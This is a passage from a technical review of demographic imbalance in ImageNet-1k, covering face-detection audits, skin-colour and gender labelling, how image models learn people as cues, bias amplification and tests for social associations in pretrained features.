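Both audits missed most of the faces in ImageNet-1k. Dulhanty found a face in 8.23% of the images, and Prabhu and Birhane found faces in fewer. Yang and colleagues, who corrected their count by hand, found faces in 17%. Among images of bridegrooms, the share with a face was 74% in Dulhanty's audit and 97.5% in the corrected count. The gap is wider for individual faces, because the corrected count includes many spectators in crowds at sports matches. With an adjustment for the extra images in that count, Dulhanty's audit covered at most about a quarter of the faces.

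This need not conflict with FaceBoxes' excellent test results. On 1,000 benchmark images that Dulhanty labelled by hand, its average precision was 99.54% overall and 93.75% for boys under 15, its worst result for any combination of age and gender. Average precision summarises performance over a range of confidence thresholds, whereas the audit used a single, strict threshold of 0.9, which discards many faces that are small, blurred or turned to one side.

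No one has checked whether the missing faces have the same mix of ages and genders as the rest. If they do, their absence does not matter. The audit reported a female share of 41.62%, but the share for all faces in ImageNet-1k would be 33% if 30% of the missing faces were female, and 51% if 55% were.

The detector may also have missed faces of some skin colours more often than others. FaceBoxes was trained on WIDER FACE, which had no demographic labels at the time. For *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) had one person label about half of its images by perceived sex and ethnicity, leaving out any with very small, blurred or hidden faces. Around 71% of the labels were White and 55% were male. A detector they trained on these images found Black people's faces noticeably less often than others. FaceBoxes is a different detector, but Dulhanty and Wong tested it only by age and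 gender, so they would have missed a similar weakness.

A method based on faces also misses everyone whose face is out of view. Dulhanty notes that it cannot measure which body types or skin colours appear alongside which objects. He gives the example of a Google image-labelling service that called a thermometer a gun in a picture where a dark-skinned hand held it and no face was visible. When someone edited the picture to lighten the hand, the label changed to "monocular".

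### Skin colour

Paid workers made the only direct count of skin colour in ImageNet, which covers a small part of the person subtree. For *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang and colleagues selected 139 categories that had inoffensive names, were easy to picture and contained at least 100 images. They took 100 random images from each, 13,900 in all. They decided against using a face detector to find the people because a detector that worked better for some groups would distort the count.

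Workers first marked everyone in the image who looked like a member of the category. They then chose each person's skin colour from "light", "medium" and "dark", and chose gender and age from similar lists. A label counted only if at least two workers, and at least half of those who had seen the image, agreed on it. Two workers were enough for 70.8% of the images. The researchers also mixed in test images with known answers and discarded the work of anyone who did badly on them.

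On average, 6.2% of a category's images had the label "dark". The categories with much higher shares mostly followed stereotypes, such as "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). "First lady" reached 51.9% because most of its photographs show Michelle Obama, who held that position while the team was building ImageNet. Without these three categories, the average for the remaining 136 is about 5.2%.

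The line between the skin-colour groups is uncertain. *Fairness is in the details*, a 2025 study of how to audit face datasets, had three non-experts sort faces by the Fitzpatrick scale. They agreed on types III and IV so rarely that the study merges the two. Lighting also affects apparent skin colour, which is partly why Moussi and colleagues chose to label ethnicity. They show two photographs of Barack Obama in which his skin appears to be different colours. Yang's workers had fewer borderline cases with three broad groups than they would have had with six, but moving the boundary of "dark" would still change the 6.2%.

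The bigger limitation is that the study leaves out people who appear incidentally, and they make up nearly all of the people in ImageNet-1k. At most three of the study's 139 categories are in ImageNet-1k, and workers ignored people who did not seem to belong to the category, such as the spectators behind a basketball player. It is reasonable to suspect that few of the incidental people in ImageNet-1k have dark skin, given how many of the photographs come from the United States and Europe, but nobody has measured this.

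### Objections to binary gender labels

All of these researchers had doubts about labelling people's gender from photographs. Dulhanty calls automated gender recognition scientifically flawed, because a face does not reveal a person's gender identity, and says it can harm people by misgendering them. A system with two labels also cannot correctly label people who are neither men nor women. Dulhanty used such a model to try to expose bias, but described its results as "masculine" and "feminine" presentation. Prabhu and Birhane acknowledge a moral paradox in using gender classifiers that they believe should not exist.

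Yang and colleagues gave their workers a third option, "unsure", for unclear cases and for people whose gender expression fits neither label. Workers used it for 58.2% of the images in the category "birth", which shows newborn babies, and for 16.5% of the images of scuba divers, whose masks and suits hide most of the cues an observer would use. A model with a cut-off at 0.5 labels each of these people male or female, and a table of percentages doesn't show which labels were close to guesses. This affects the 2019 audit directly, because scuba diver is also a category in ImageNet-1k.

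The main argument for collecting the labels anyway is that a skew is hard to measure without them. Yang and colleagues point out that the overall breakdown can be roughly right even when individual labels are wrong. They withheld the labels for individual images, because a wrong label could distress the person pictured, and planned to use them only in a tool for rebalancing categories. But errors cancel out in a total only if they are about equally common in both directions, and the 2019 gender model's were not. The correction formula assumes that everyone is either a man or a woman, so it does not solve this problem for anyone else.

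### Audits since 2024

No newer count of age, gender or skin colour in ImageNet seems to exist. *ConceptScope* (2025) applies an automated method to ImageNet-1k to find visual concepts that are unusually common in a category, such as East Asian cultural settings in "bridegroom" and mannequins in "necklace", but it does not count the people.

The closest recent equivalent is *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a collection of captioned web images. It reports on boxes drawn around whole people, which can include those whose faces are hidden. About 42% of the boxes are labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest labelled mixed or unclear. Women therefore make up about 45% of the people labelled as men or women. More than half of the boxes are labelled "unclear" for race or ethnicity. If those people had been forced into a group, as the 2019 audit did with gender,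 the results would have looked complete but relied on very uncertain judgements.

Software for counting people by apparent gender has improved. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures, and every model matched human labels of perceived gender more than 94% of the time. However, most of those pictures showed gender clearly, which a picture of a distant angler or a diver in a mask does not.

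A smaller study with hand labelling could estimate the overall gender balance of ImageNet-1k more reliably. Yang and colleagues have published the positions of its faces, including those the 2019 audit missed. If several people labelled a random sample of 2,000 of these faces, with "unsure" as an option, the sampling error in the female share would be about two percentage points.

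## How a model learns demographic patterns during pretraining

A network can learn from differences in the age, gender and skin colour of people in its training images, even when the labels do not describe those people, because training reinforces any visible pattern that helps predict the correct category.

### How a bystander becomes a cue

For each training photograph, the network turns its 1,000 category scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Its error, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct category. Training then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the final layer, the change for category k is

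Δw_k = η (t_k − p_k) φ(x)

where η is a small step size, t_k is 1 for the correct category and 0 for all others, p_k is the probability the network gave to category k, and φ(x) is the list of features.

Suppose a photograph shows an angler holding a tench, and the network gives "tench" a probability of 10%. Training adds 0.9η times the features to the tench weights, where η is the learning rate. Some of these features may respond to olive-green scales and others to fingers, a cap or a face, but all are multiplied by the same factor. Training also lowers the weights of the same features for the other 999 categories.

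One photograph barely changes the weights, but a category has about 1,300 photographs. If a feature is equally common in all categories, the increases and decreases in its weights roughly cancel out. If it is more common in tench photographs, its weight for tench tends to end up positive. Training also adjusts the earlier layers, so the network can become better at detecting hands and faces even though no category is named after them.

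The changes shrink as p_k approaches the correct value. Once the network can predict "tench" from hands and faces, less error remains to make it learn what the fish looks like.

### How much a face changes the odds

The software that Dulhanty and Wong used labelled 92.4% of the faces in tench photographs male, compared with 11.7% in golden retriever photographs. If a picture contains one face and could show either animal, Bayes' rule gives the effect of a male face:

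odds of tench after seeing the face = odds before × (0.924 / 0.117) ≈ odds before × 7.9

A female face divides the odds by about 11.6. The effect on the final probability depends on how well the animal is visible:

| What the animal alone suggests | Probability of tench from the animal alone | With a male face | With a female face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly a tench (1,000 to 1) | 99.9% | 99.99% | 98.9% |
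| Could be either (1 to 1) | 50% | 89% | 8% |
| More like a retriever (1 to 3) | 25% | 72% | 3% |

A face in the photograph hardly affects the model's prediction when the fish is in plain view, but it determines the prediction when the fish is a dark shape at the edge of the frame. The face doesn't help the model tell a tench from a gar, another fish, because about 93% of the faces in gar photographs are also labelled male.

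These figures include the audit software's errors, and the software may have counted some of the retrievers as people. The calculation shows how a cue works, but 7.9 doesn't measure anything inside a network.

It also assumes that a network weighs evidence perfectly. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that networks rely too heavily on cues that are easy to extract. They trained a common network, ResNet-18, on images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. When both colours were right 90% of the time, the network relied more on the larger shape. When one shape was four times the size of the other, the network favoured the larger one even if it was the less reliable guide. An angler usually takes up more of a photograph than the fish does, so a network learning to label fish may rely too heavily on the angler.

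### Evidence that models use people as cues

Several experiments have looked for this effect in the tench category. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) altered pictures as little as possible to make a classifier more confident that they showed a tench. Human fingers, and sometimes faces, appeared in some of the altered pictures. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reproduced the result with another method. Two newer models, which had first trained on the much larger ImageNet-22k, produced such irrelevant features only in some cases. The larger dataset may be the reason, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

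A network that uses people as a cue for an object may still recognise the object without them. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested an earlier suggestion that a model did badly on images of tench without people. The model recognised all 40 tench that people were holding and 39 of 40 in nets, but it was less accurate on tench underwater. These results fit the table above, since a fish in a net is easy to see.

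These tests all concern people in general, so they don't show that a man's hands make "tench" more likely than a woman's would. That claim is an inference from the audit and from how training works.

### Why rare groups have little influence

Scarcity has its effect through the loss, which is an average over all the photographs and can therefore be split by group:

L = Σ_g (n_g / n) L_g

where n_g is the number of photographs of group g, n is the total, and L_g is the average loss for that group. In the 2019 audit, people who looked 60 or over supplied 1.71% of the faces. Even if every photograph showed exactly one person, lowering the average loss for everyone else by 0.01 would help as much as lowering it for older people by 0.57. Most photographs show nobody, so the real share is smaller still.

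In ImageNet-1k's "neck brace" category, different features may help a network recognize braces on different skin tones, because a white brace contrasts strongly with dark skin and a beige one with pale skin. If few of the photographs show dark skin, features that help only with those photographs will barely lower the average loss, and the network may never learn them. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) points out the extreme case, in which a classifier trained purely for accuracy on two very uneven labels learns to give the common label every time. This explains why scarcity should matter, but not how much worse ImageNet features are for any particular group.

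### The basketball category

Scarcity in one part of a dataset can also create a spurious correlation in another. Stock and Cisse (2017) suggested this in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* after examining how the ResNet-101 network represented ImageNet's "basketball" category.

Their method relied on adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to make a network give a wrong answer. They altered each picture in up to ten small steps. Pictures that the network still classified correctly after ten steps were "prototypes", the most typical of the category as the network had learned it. Pictures that it got wrong after a single step were "criticisms", which fitted the category poorly. Stock and Cisse then inspected a selection of each:

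| Basketball pictures | Show at least one Black person | Show at least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

"ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy" (Stock and Cisse, 2018) tested a network trained on ImageNet with pairs of similar pictures from the internet in which the main visible difference was skin colour. The network labelled all the pictures of Black people "basketball" and gave the others different labels.

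Stock and Cisse hypothesize that a network links basketball to Black people, even though the category itself is balanced, because Black people are rarer in the other categories. The network has to separate basketball from 999 alternatives, so the differences between categories matter more than the balance within one. Nobody has counted how often each group appears in the other categories, but suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the pictures of people there show a Black person and 90% show a white person. The corresponding figures for basketball are 53% and 55%. A Black person in the picture would then multiply the odds of "basketball" by 53/5, or 10.6, and a white person would multiply them by 55/90, or 0.6.

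Stock and Cisse left the hypothesis for future work. The prototypes could have other explanations. For example, if more of the pictures of Black players came from professional games, the network could have been responding to jerseys and arenas. In one picture they analysed, the most influential areas included the player's jersey as well as skin. The matched pairs make this explanation less likely, but the researchers picked the pairs themselves, and two photographs of different people always differ in more than skin colour.

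If the hypothesis is right, a developer would need to balance each category separately and also make the demographic proportions similar across categories.

### Training without labels

Many newer models learn from pictures without category labels. They therefore don't learn to treat a face as evidence for the label "tench", but they still learn from the same photographs. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that choosing the pictures is itself a form of human supervision. Photographers decide what to put in the centre of the frame, and dataset builders decide which photographs to keep.

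In *contrastive learning*, a program makes two altered versions of a photograph, usually by cropping it and changing its colours. Training makes the features of the two versions similar, and different from those of other photographs. If an angler stands in the middle of the photograph, he will probably appear in both crops, while his fish may appear in only one, so features that describe him are enough to match the crops.

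Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced which parts of two ImageNet fish pictures made a model's features for them similar. Three models trained without category labels responded to the people in the pictures and barely to the fish. The researchers then trained a new final layer on each model's features to tell 16 kinds of fish apart, and tested it again on only the pictures with people, after balancing the number of pictures of each kind.

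| Model | How it learned | Accuracy, all fish pictures | Accuracy, pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | Category labels | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures to captions | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | Matching altered versions | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Matching altered versions | 83.1% | 75.6% |

Accuracy fell least for the model trained with labels, which seem to have helped by training the network to attend to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data, because the methods amplified some features and suppressed others. Still, a method can favour people in the centre of a picture only if the dataset contains such pictures.

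Other models learn by predicting missing pixels. ViT-MAE, for example, trains on pictures with 75% of their area hidden. When a tench is visible but the area above it is hidden, the model can predict that area more accurately if it has learned that an angler's chest is usually there. In their tests, Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023) found more social associations in such models than in contrastive ones, and they suggest a similar explanation in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*.

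### When a model exaggerates the pattern

A model's predictions can be more skewed than its training data, which researchers call *bias amplification*. Zhao and colleagues measured it in 2017 with imSitu, a set of pictures labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training pictures, but the trained model identified the cook as a woman in 84% of its cooking predictions.

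Across the activities studied, the share of the more common gender rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points. For objects in COCO, the set of everyday scenes, it rose by 3.6 points. The increase was larger where one gender already made up more than 70% of the data, at 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects.

Training a model for accuracy can be enough to amplify bias. If 67% of cooks are women and a picture gives no clue to the cook's gender, always guessing "woman" is right 67% of the time, while guessing "woman" for a random 67% of such pictures and "man" for the rest is right only 56% of the time. A model that identified the gender correctly in half the pictures and always guessed "woman" in the rest would report 83.5% women, almost exactly what Zhao and colleagues found. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows mathematically that even the best possible classifier may amplify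 bias when its features distinguish the classes less well than the classes' overall frequencies do.

The cooking result does not carry over directly to ImageNet-1k, because Zhao's models had to predict a gender and ImageNet-1k models do not. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, also criticised Zhao's measure for mixing different types of amplification and ignoring how common each group is overall. Their replacement can measure amplification from a person's group to the predicted category, which is the direction that matters for ImageNet-1k.

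*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used that measure to find out when amplification occurs. The researchers divided small pictures of objects into two classes and turned some of the pictures into negatives, creating an artificial "group" that a network could recognise easily. In one test, 80% of one class and 20% of the other were negatives, the same skew as in the allergy clinic's photographs of women and men.

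The network amplified the bias most strongly early in training. It soon did well on pictures whose group matched their class, but its accuracy on the rarer combinations started very low and rose slowly. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network had to recognise negatives and the object was the group, it reduced the bias early in training. They then blended pairs of pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. The network amplified the bias mainly when the group picture was more visible.

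This suggests that, for ImageNet, amplification is most likely where a person is easier to recognise than the labelled object, as with a large angler and a small fish. But image negatives are a crude stand-in for gender or skin colour, and Hall and colleagues tested only two classes and two groups at a time.

The size of the network also affects amplification, which Hall and colleagues found to be lowest at intermediate sizes. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) tested image generators trained on celebrity photographs, 58% of them of women. A shallow model produced women and men in nearly the same proportions as the photographs, while deeper models exaggerated the majority. A shallow model with almost as many weights as a deep one did not exaggerate it, which suggests that depth, not the number of weights, is the cause.

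Settings chosen after training can also add to the skew. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) examined guidance, a setting that makes a picture follow its text prompt more closely. Guidance in the image generator SD3 amplified the majority gender in 75.0% of the cases tested for mostly male occupations and 70.8% for mostly female ones. The researchers used workforce figures to determine the majority gender in each occupation, so the result shows a departure from the US workforce and may not match the skew in SD3's training pictures.

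## Tests for demographic associations in pretrained features

If a network uses people as cues during pretraining, some trace of this should remain in the features that a developer downloads. Several studies have tested whether, for example, the features of office pictures are closer to those of pictures of men than to those of pictures of women. Another study trained simple classifiers to predict a person's age, race and gender from the features. Both approaches examine the pretrained model before anyone adapts it to a task.

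### The Image Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to measure how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories. If someone sorts faster when "male" shares a button with "career" than when it shares one with "family", psychologists infer that the person associates men with careers. Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted this idea to vision models by replacing speed with the similarity between features. Their Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) compares four sets of pictures. For gender and career, the sets are:

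- X: 40 pictures of men and boys
- Y: 40 pictures of women and girls
- A: 21 pictures related to careers, such as offices
- B: 21 pictures related to family, such as children and homes

The model turns each picture into a list of features. The similarity of two lists, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each picture of a person, w, then gets an association score:

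s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that the picture is more similar to the career pictures than to the family pictures. The effect size, d, compares the scores of the two groups of people:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose three pictures of men score 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, and three pictures of women score 0.03, 0.00 and −0.03. The means are 0.04 and 0.00, and the standard deviation of all six scores is 0.0316, so d is 1.26.

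A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. It pools the six pictures, splits them into two groups of three in every possible way, and counts the splits that give a larger gap than the real one. Only one of the 20 possible splits does, by putting 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 together, so p = 1/20, or 0.05.

By convention, an effect size d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, and the maximum is 2. Because d measures the gap relative to the spread of the scores, a "large" effect can come from a tiny difference in the features. For instance, dividing every score in the example by 100 would leave both d and p unchanged.

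The effect size d compares groups, so a positive d for gender and career doesn't require pictures of men to be closer to career than to family. When Brinkmann and colleagues plotted the features of ViT-MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, pictures of women were closer to family than to career, while pictures of men were about equally close to both.

### Results for two models trained without labels

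Steed and Caliskan tested two models trained on ImageNet-1k without its labels. SimCLRv2 uses contrastive learning, which matches altered versions of the same photograph. iGPT shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and learns to predict each pixel from the ones before it.

The researchers reproduced 15 human IATs. Where an IAT had used pictures, they mostly kept the originals, often fewer than ten per group. Where it had used words, they searched for matching pictures, mainly on Google, and chose ones with plain backgrounds where possible. They also chose family pictures with equal numbers of men and women, so that the family set would not contain more women.

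The table gives effect sizes for nine of the tests, with p-values in brackets. A positive number means the model's associations are in the direction described.

| Association | Pictures per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 40 | 0.62 (< 0.01) | 0.74 (< 0.001) |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| Young people with pleasant things, old people with unpleasant | 6 | 0.42 (0.24) | 0.59 (0.16) |
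| Light skin with pleasant things, dark skin with unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (< 0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
| Thin people with pleasant things, fat people with unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 (< 0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (< 0.01) |
| European Americans with pleasant things, African Americans with unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |
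| Other people with pleasant things, Arab-Muslims with unpleasant | 10 | 0.86 (0.02) | 1.06 (< 0.01) |
| Flowers with pleasant things, insects with unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (< 0.001) |

Steed and Caliskan report that their models replicated eight of the 15 human biases. They counted a bias as replicated if p was below 0.1 in at least one model, a lenient standard. The eight include the flower–insect test, which does not measure a social bias, and two versions of the weapon test. Only the gender–career and Arab-Muslim tests had p below 0.05 in both models.

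Eight of 15 is still more than chance would explain. If the models had no associations and their results were independent, each test would have a 19% chance of passing in at least one of them, so about three of the 15 would pass. To check the method, the researchers randomly shuffled the pictures in the flower and insect test 1,000 times. The test gave a false positive at the 0.1 level in 10.3% of cases, close to the expected 10%.

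The age test is inconclusive. Effect sizes of 0.42 and 0.59 would matter if they were real, but with six young and six old faces, chance could easily produce them. Brinkmann and colleagues later obtained −0.40 for a large iGPT model on the same test. Small sample size is a less convincing explanation for the split result on gender and science, since that test had 40 pictures of each gender.

### Sensitivity to the choice of pictures

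Steed and Caliskan also collected a second set of pictures, with 20 each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and used them to run further tests on iGPT. The gender–career effect remained, at 0.81, but the gender–science effect fell from 0.44 to 0.00. The race effect reversed, from −0.62 with six original IAT pictures per group to 1.16 with 40 new pictures per group (p < 0.001), the latter linking white people with pleasant things. The model was the same each time, so a result from a handful of pictures is weak evidence about a whole social group.

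In the new pictures, the gender–career effect also varied by race. The effect size was 0.97 between white men and white women, but only 0.20 (p = 0.27) between white men and Black women. Black men were more closely associated with careers than white men were (0.89). Steed and Caliskan suggest that ImageNet may contain few photographs of Black men in less stereotypical settings, but they did not count such photographs.

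In one experiment, researchers cropped five artificial male faces and five artificial female faces below the neck and had iGPT complete each picture eight times. For the female faces, 52.5% of the completions showed a bikini or a low-cut top. For the male faces, 42.5% showed a suit or other career clothing, and 7.5% showed a bare chest or a low-cut top. This fits the 2019 audit, which found mostly female faces in ImageNet-1k's bikini category and mostly male faces among its suits. Ten faces are a small sample, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's choice of career or family pictures.

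### What an untrained network reveals

In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) ran 39 association tests on ResNet-50 networks. Eleven were trained on ImageNet-1k without labels, each by a different method, and one was trained with labels. For comparison, they also tested untrained networks with random weights.

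The random networks should have shown no social associations, but they produced many significant results. Their average effect size for gender and career was 0.62, the same as iGPT's. They also linked thin people (1.88) and light skin (1.40) with pleasant things, two of the associations that Steed and Caliskan had found in iGPT but not in SimCLRv2.

The associations in untrained networks cannot have come from ImageNet. Sirotkin and colleagues suspected that the test pictures caused them, because pictures of pleasant things tend to be brighter than pictures of unpleasant things, and pictures of light skin are brighter than pictures of dark skin. To test this, they shuffled the pixels in the pictures of people, which kept the colours but left nothing recognisable. The untrained networks' effect sizes were still 1.80 for weight and 1.01 for skin colour. The gender–career effect disappeared (−0.16),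 so it must have depended on how the pixels were arranged, perhaps through framing or texture.

A significant iEAT result is therefore not enough to show that a model learned a stereotype. A similar effect size in an untrained network doesn't rule out learning either, because training changes the features so much that the two effects could have different causes. The clearest sign of learning is in the flower and insect test, where the effect size was −0.54 in the untrained networks and between 0.79 and 1.81 in the five contrastive ones. Steed and Caliskan did not test an untrained version of either of their models, so it is unclear how much of their gender–career result came from training.

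### How the training method changes the associations

Sirotkin and colleagues found large differences between networks trained on the same photographs. At a threshold of p = 0.01, the contrastive networks each had between 8 and 12 significant associations in their final features. A network that learned to sort pictures into clusters had two, and one that learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated had none. For gender and career alone, effect sizes ranged from −0.23 for the rotation method to 0.83 for one of the contrastive methods, with 0.69 for training with labels.

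The researchers suggest that contrastive training amplifies accidental resemblances. It rewards a network for giving similar pictures similar features, so if pictures of women and pictures of homes happen to look alike, their features may move closer together. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. The evidence that contrastive methods produce more associations is also fairly weak, because it comes from a comparison of five contrastive networks with five others that gave p = 0.049.

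More accurate networks did not always have more associations. One network, trained to work out how two patches of a picture fit together, was among the least accurate at recognising objects but had one of the highest numbers of associations.

Sirotkin and colleagues also made a preliminary test of whether the associations were linked to errors. They trained new final layers on two of the networks to classify the relationship between people in a photograph as professional, family, friends or a couple. The contrastive network, SimCLR, had a stronger gender–career association than the clustering network. It recognised 72.7% of the all-female professional groups, compared with 81.8% for the clustering network, but did better than that network on the all-male ones. These percentages match 8 and 9 correct answers out of 11, so the gap on all-female groups may be a single photograph.

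### Opposite associations from the same data

The studies so far mostly used convolutional networks. Brinkmann and colleagues applied the iEAT to six vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides a picture into patches. Five of the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of the full ImageNet, and the sixth, ViT-MoCo, on ImageNet-1k.

Some models trained on the same data had opposite associations. BEiT and ViT-MAE learn in much the same way, but in the race test BEiT had an effect size of 1.28, linking European Americans with pleasant things, while ViT-MAE had −0.81, linking African Americans with them. The opposite signs suggest that stereotypes do not pass directly from the photographs into the features.

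But the race test has only six pictures per group. In Steed and Caliskan's weapon test, which had the same number, an effect size of 0.86 gave p = 0.07, so −0.81 could plausibly be due to chance. The iEAT also may not work properly on these two models. Steed and Caliskan included flowers and insects as a check, because nearly everyone finds flowers more pleasant. BEiT and ViT-MAE had effect sizes of −1.02 and −1.15, the reverse of the expected result. With 35 pictures per group, chance is an unlikely explanation. This failure makes the models' iEAT results for social groups less trustworthy too.

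Other associations had the same direction in all six models. The gender–career effect ranged from 0.14 to 1.41, and the effect linking Arab-Muslims with unpleasant things ranged from 0.55 to 1.24. Brinkmann and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the associations come from the training data. The consistency could also come from the test pictures, which were the same for every model. The untrained networks' gender–career result makes this a serious possibility.

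Larger models had weaker associations on average. Across the three sizes of iGPT tested, the effect for thin and fat people fell from 1.69 in the smallest to 0.75 in the largest. The researchers suggest that larger models can represent objects in more detail and so rely less on irrelevant cues.

There is no reliable ranking of training methods. Brinkmann and colleagues found fewer associations in contrastive and similar models than in models that predict missing pixels. This is compatible with the results of Sirotkin and colleagues, who compared contrastive methods with different alternatives. Tsurumi and Beretta (2025) tested ten vision transformers and report in *Social Bias in Vision Transformers* that contrastive models strengthen stereotyped associations in the features, which is harder to reconcile with Brinkmann's finding. They, too, found persistent links between gender and career.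 *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* reports that, among models that learn from pictures and text together, the choice of dataset affected bias most and the design of the network very little.

### Reading age, race and gender from features

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a frozen network's features to find out what information they contain. It works like the new final layer in fixed-feature transfer. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) trained probes on VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, three common networks with ImageNet weights. They used images from FairFace, a collection of faces with labels for seven racial groups, nine age bands and two genders. Each probe had to choose among all 126 combinations of these labels, such as "White,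 20–29, Female".

The probes did very well on the faces they had trained on, at least in the middle layers of ResNet50 and InceptionV3, but poorly on new faces. The researchers used at most 128 faces per combination, 90% of them for training, so each probe had fewer than 14,600 training faces. The ResNet50 layer they examined most closely produces about 100,000 numbers per picture at the standard input size. With so many more numbers than faces, a linear classifier could fit even randomly assigned training labels almost perfectly, so the probes' good training results mean little.

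The features may still contain demographic information despite the probe's poor accuracy on new faces. Choosing between 126 combinations of age, gender and race is hard, and a prediction with the right gender and race still counts as wrong if it puts a 39-year-old in the 40–49 band. Many of the common errors were of this kind. Krug and Stober also think that a more complex classifier would generalise better.

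The researchers also compared demographic groups without using the probes. For each combination of age, race and gender, they averaged the network's responses to up to 640 faces and drew the result as a coloured map. The maps differed most by age, especially for children under three and people over 70. Differences between racial groups were weaker. Gender differences appeared mainly between the ages of 10 and 59, when hairstyles, make-up and facial hair are more likely to distinguish women from men. The researchers judged the maps by eye, so the comparison is imprecise, but all three networks showed the same general pattern.

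Age may stand out because it changes the texture of skin and the shape of the face. Networks that learn to recognise animals and objects need texture features, and these would respond to wrinkles whether or not ImageNet contained the right proportion of older people. Krug and Stober did not test untrained networks or networks trained on other datasets, and they leave it to future work to determine whether ImageNet is responsible.

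### From readable features to unfair decisions

Even a probe that could read age perfectly would not show that a model treats older people unfairly, because the final layer may ignore age, just as it may ignore gender. Suppose the allergy clinic retrains only that layer, and let v be the average difference in features between older and younger patients whose skin reactions are the same. Age then changes the model's score for "reaction" by

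w · v

where w is the new layer's list of weights. A probe can show that v exists, but w comes from the clinic's own photographs. If w · v is zero, the age difference in the features does not shift the average score at all. If most of the clinic's photographs of reactions show older patients, training will probably make w · v positive, and the model may wrongly report reactions in older patients more often.

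Information about age can also be useful. Krug and Stober say that features that cannot distinguish racial groups or genders would be preferable for a loan decision, but that a model used in personalised medicine may need to tell groups apart. A reaction may look different on older skin, so a model that ignored age could miss it.

The tests can also miss a real problem. If the features describe redness less accurately on older skin, the clinic's model will make more mistakes with older patients even if w · v is zero. Neither an association test with pleasant and unpleasant pictures nor a probe for age would reveal this, because both measure demographic information that is present in the features. Underrepresentation can leave the features without information that the task needs. ImageNet-1k contains few older faces, so this may be the greater risk for older patients.

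### The missing balanced twin

It is also unclear how much ImageNet's demographic imbalance contributed to the associations. Steed and Caliskan point out that "wedding" is one of the words represented by their pleasant pictures. If white people appear with wedding clothes more often than Black people do, a model could learn to place white people closer to pleasant things. For gender and career, they cite a finding from another dataset, OpenImages, in which women appear more often in homes and hotels and men more often on industrial and construction sites. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by changing the photographs and retraining the models.

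The direct test of whether ImageNet's demographic imbalance causes these associations would be to train two networks with the same design, training method and number of photographs. One would use ImageNet-1k as it is, and the other would use a version in which every category has similar proportions of people of different ages, genders and skin colours. If the gender–career effect were 0.7 in the first network and 0.1 in the second, the imbalance would be the likely cause of most of it. If it were 0.7 in both, the cause would have to be something else, such as the training method or the test pictures. Each version would need several training runs, since random differences between runs could also change the result.

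None of these studies made that comparison. Sirotkin and colleagues changed the training method but kept the photographs the same, and Krug and Stober compared networks all trained on ImageNet. Brinkmann and colleagues came closest by training some models on extra photographs in which software had changed people's apparent gender.

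## What happened when the pretraining images were changed

None of the tests of pretrained features compared a network trained on ImageNet-1k with one trained on a fully balanced copy. But researchers have removed categories from ImageNet, designed a tool to balance others, blurred faces, removed people altogether, and edited photographs to change people's apparent gender. Most of these changes were meant to repair the dataset or protect privacy. To test whether the people in the photographs cause a model's bias, researchers would have to train models on both the original and changed versions and compare their bias. So far, they have done this only with the photographs edited to change apparent gender.

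| Change | Alters ImageNet-1k | Models trained on both versions | Demographic bias compared in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing categories of people | No | No | No |
| Balancing categories of people | No | No | No |
| Blurring faces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Editing apparent gender | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Filtering the categories of people

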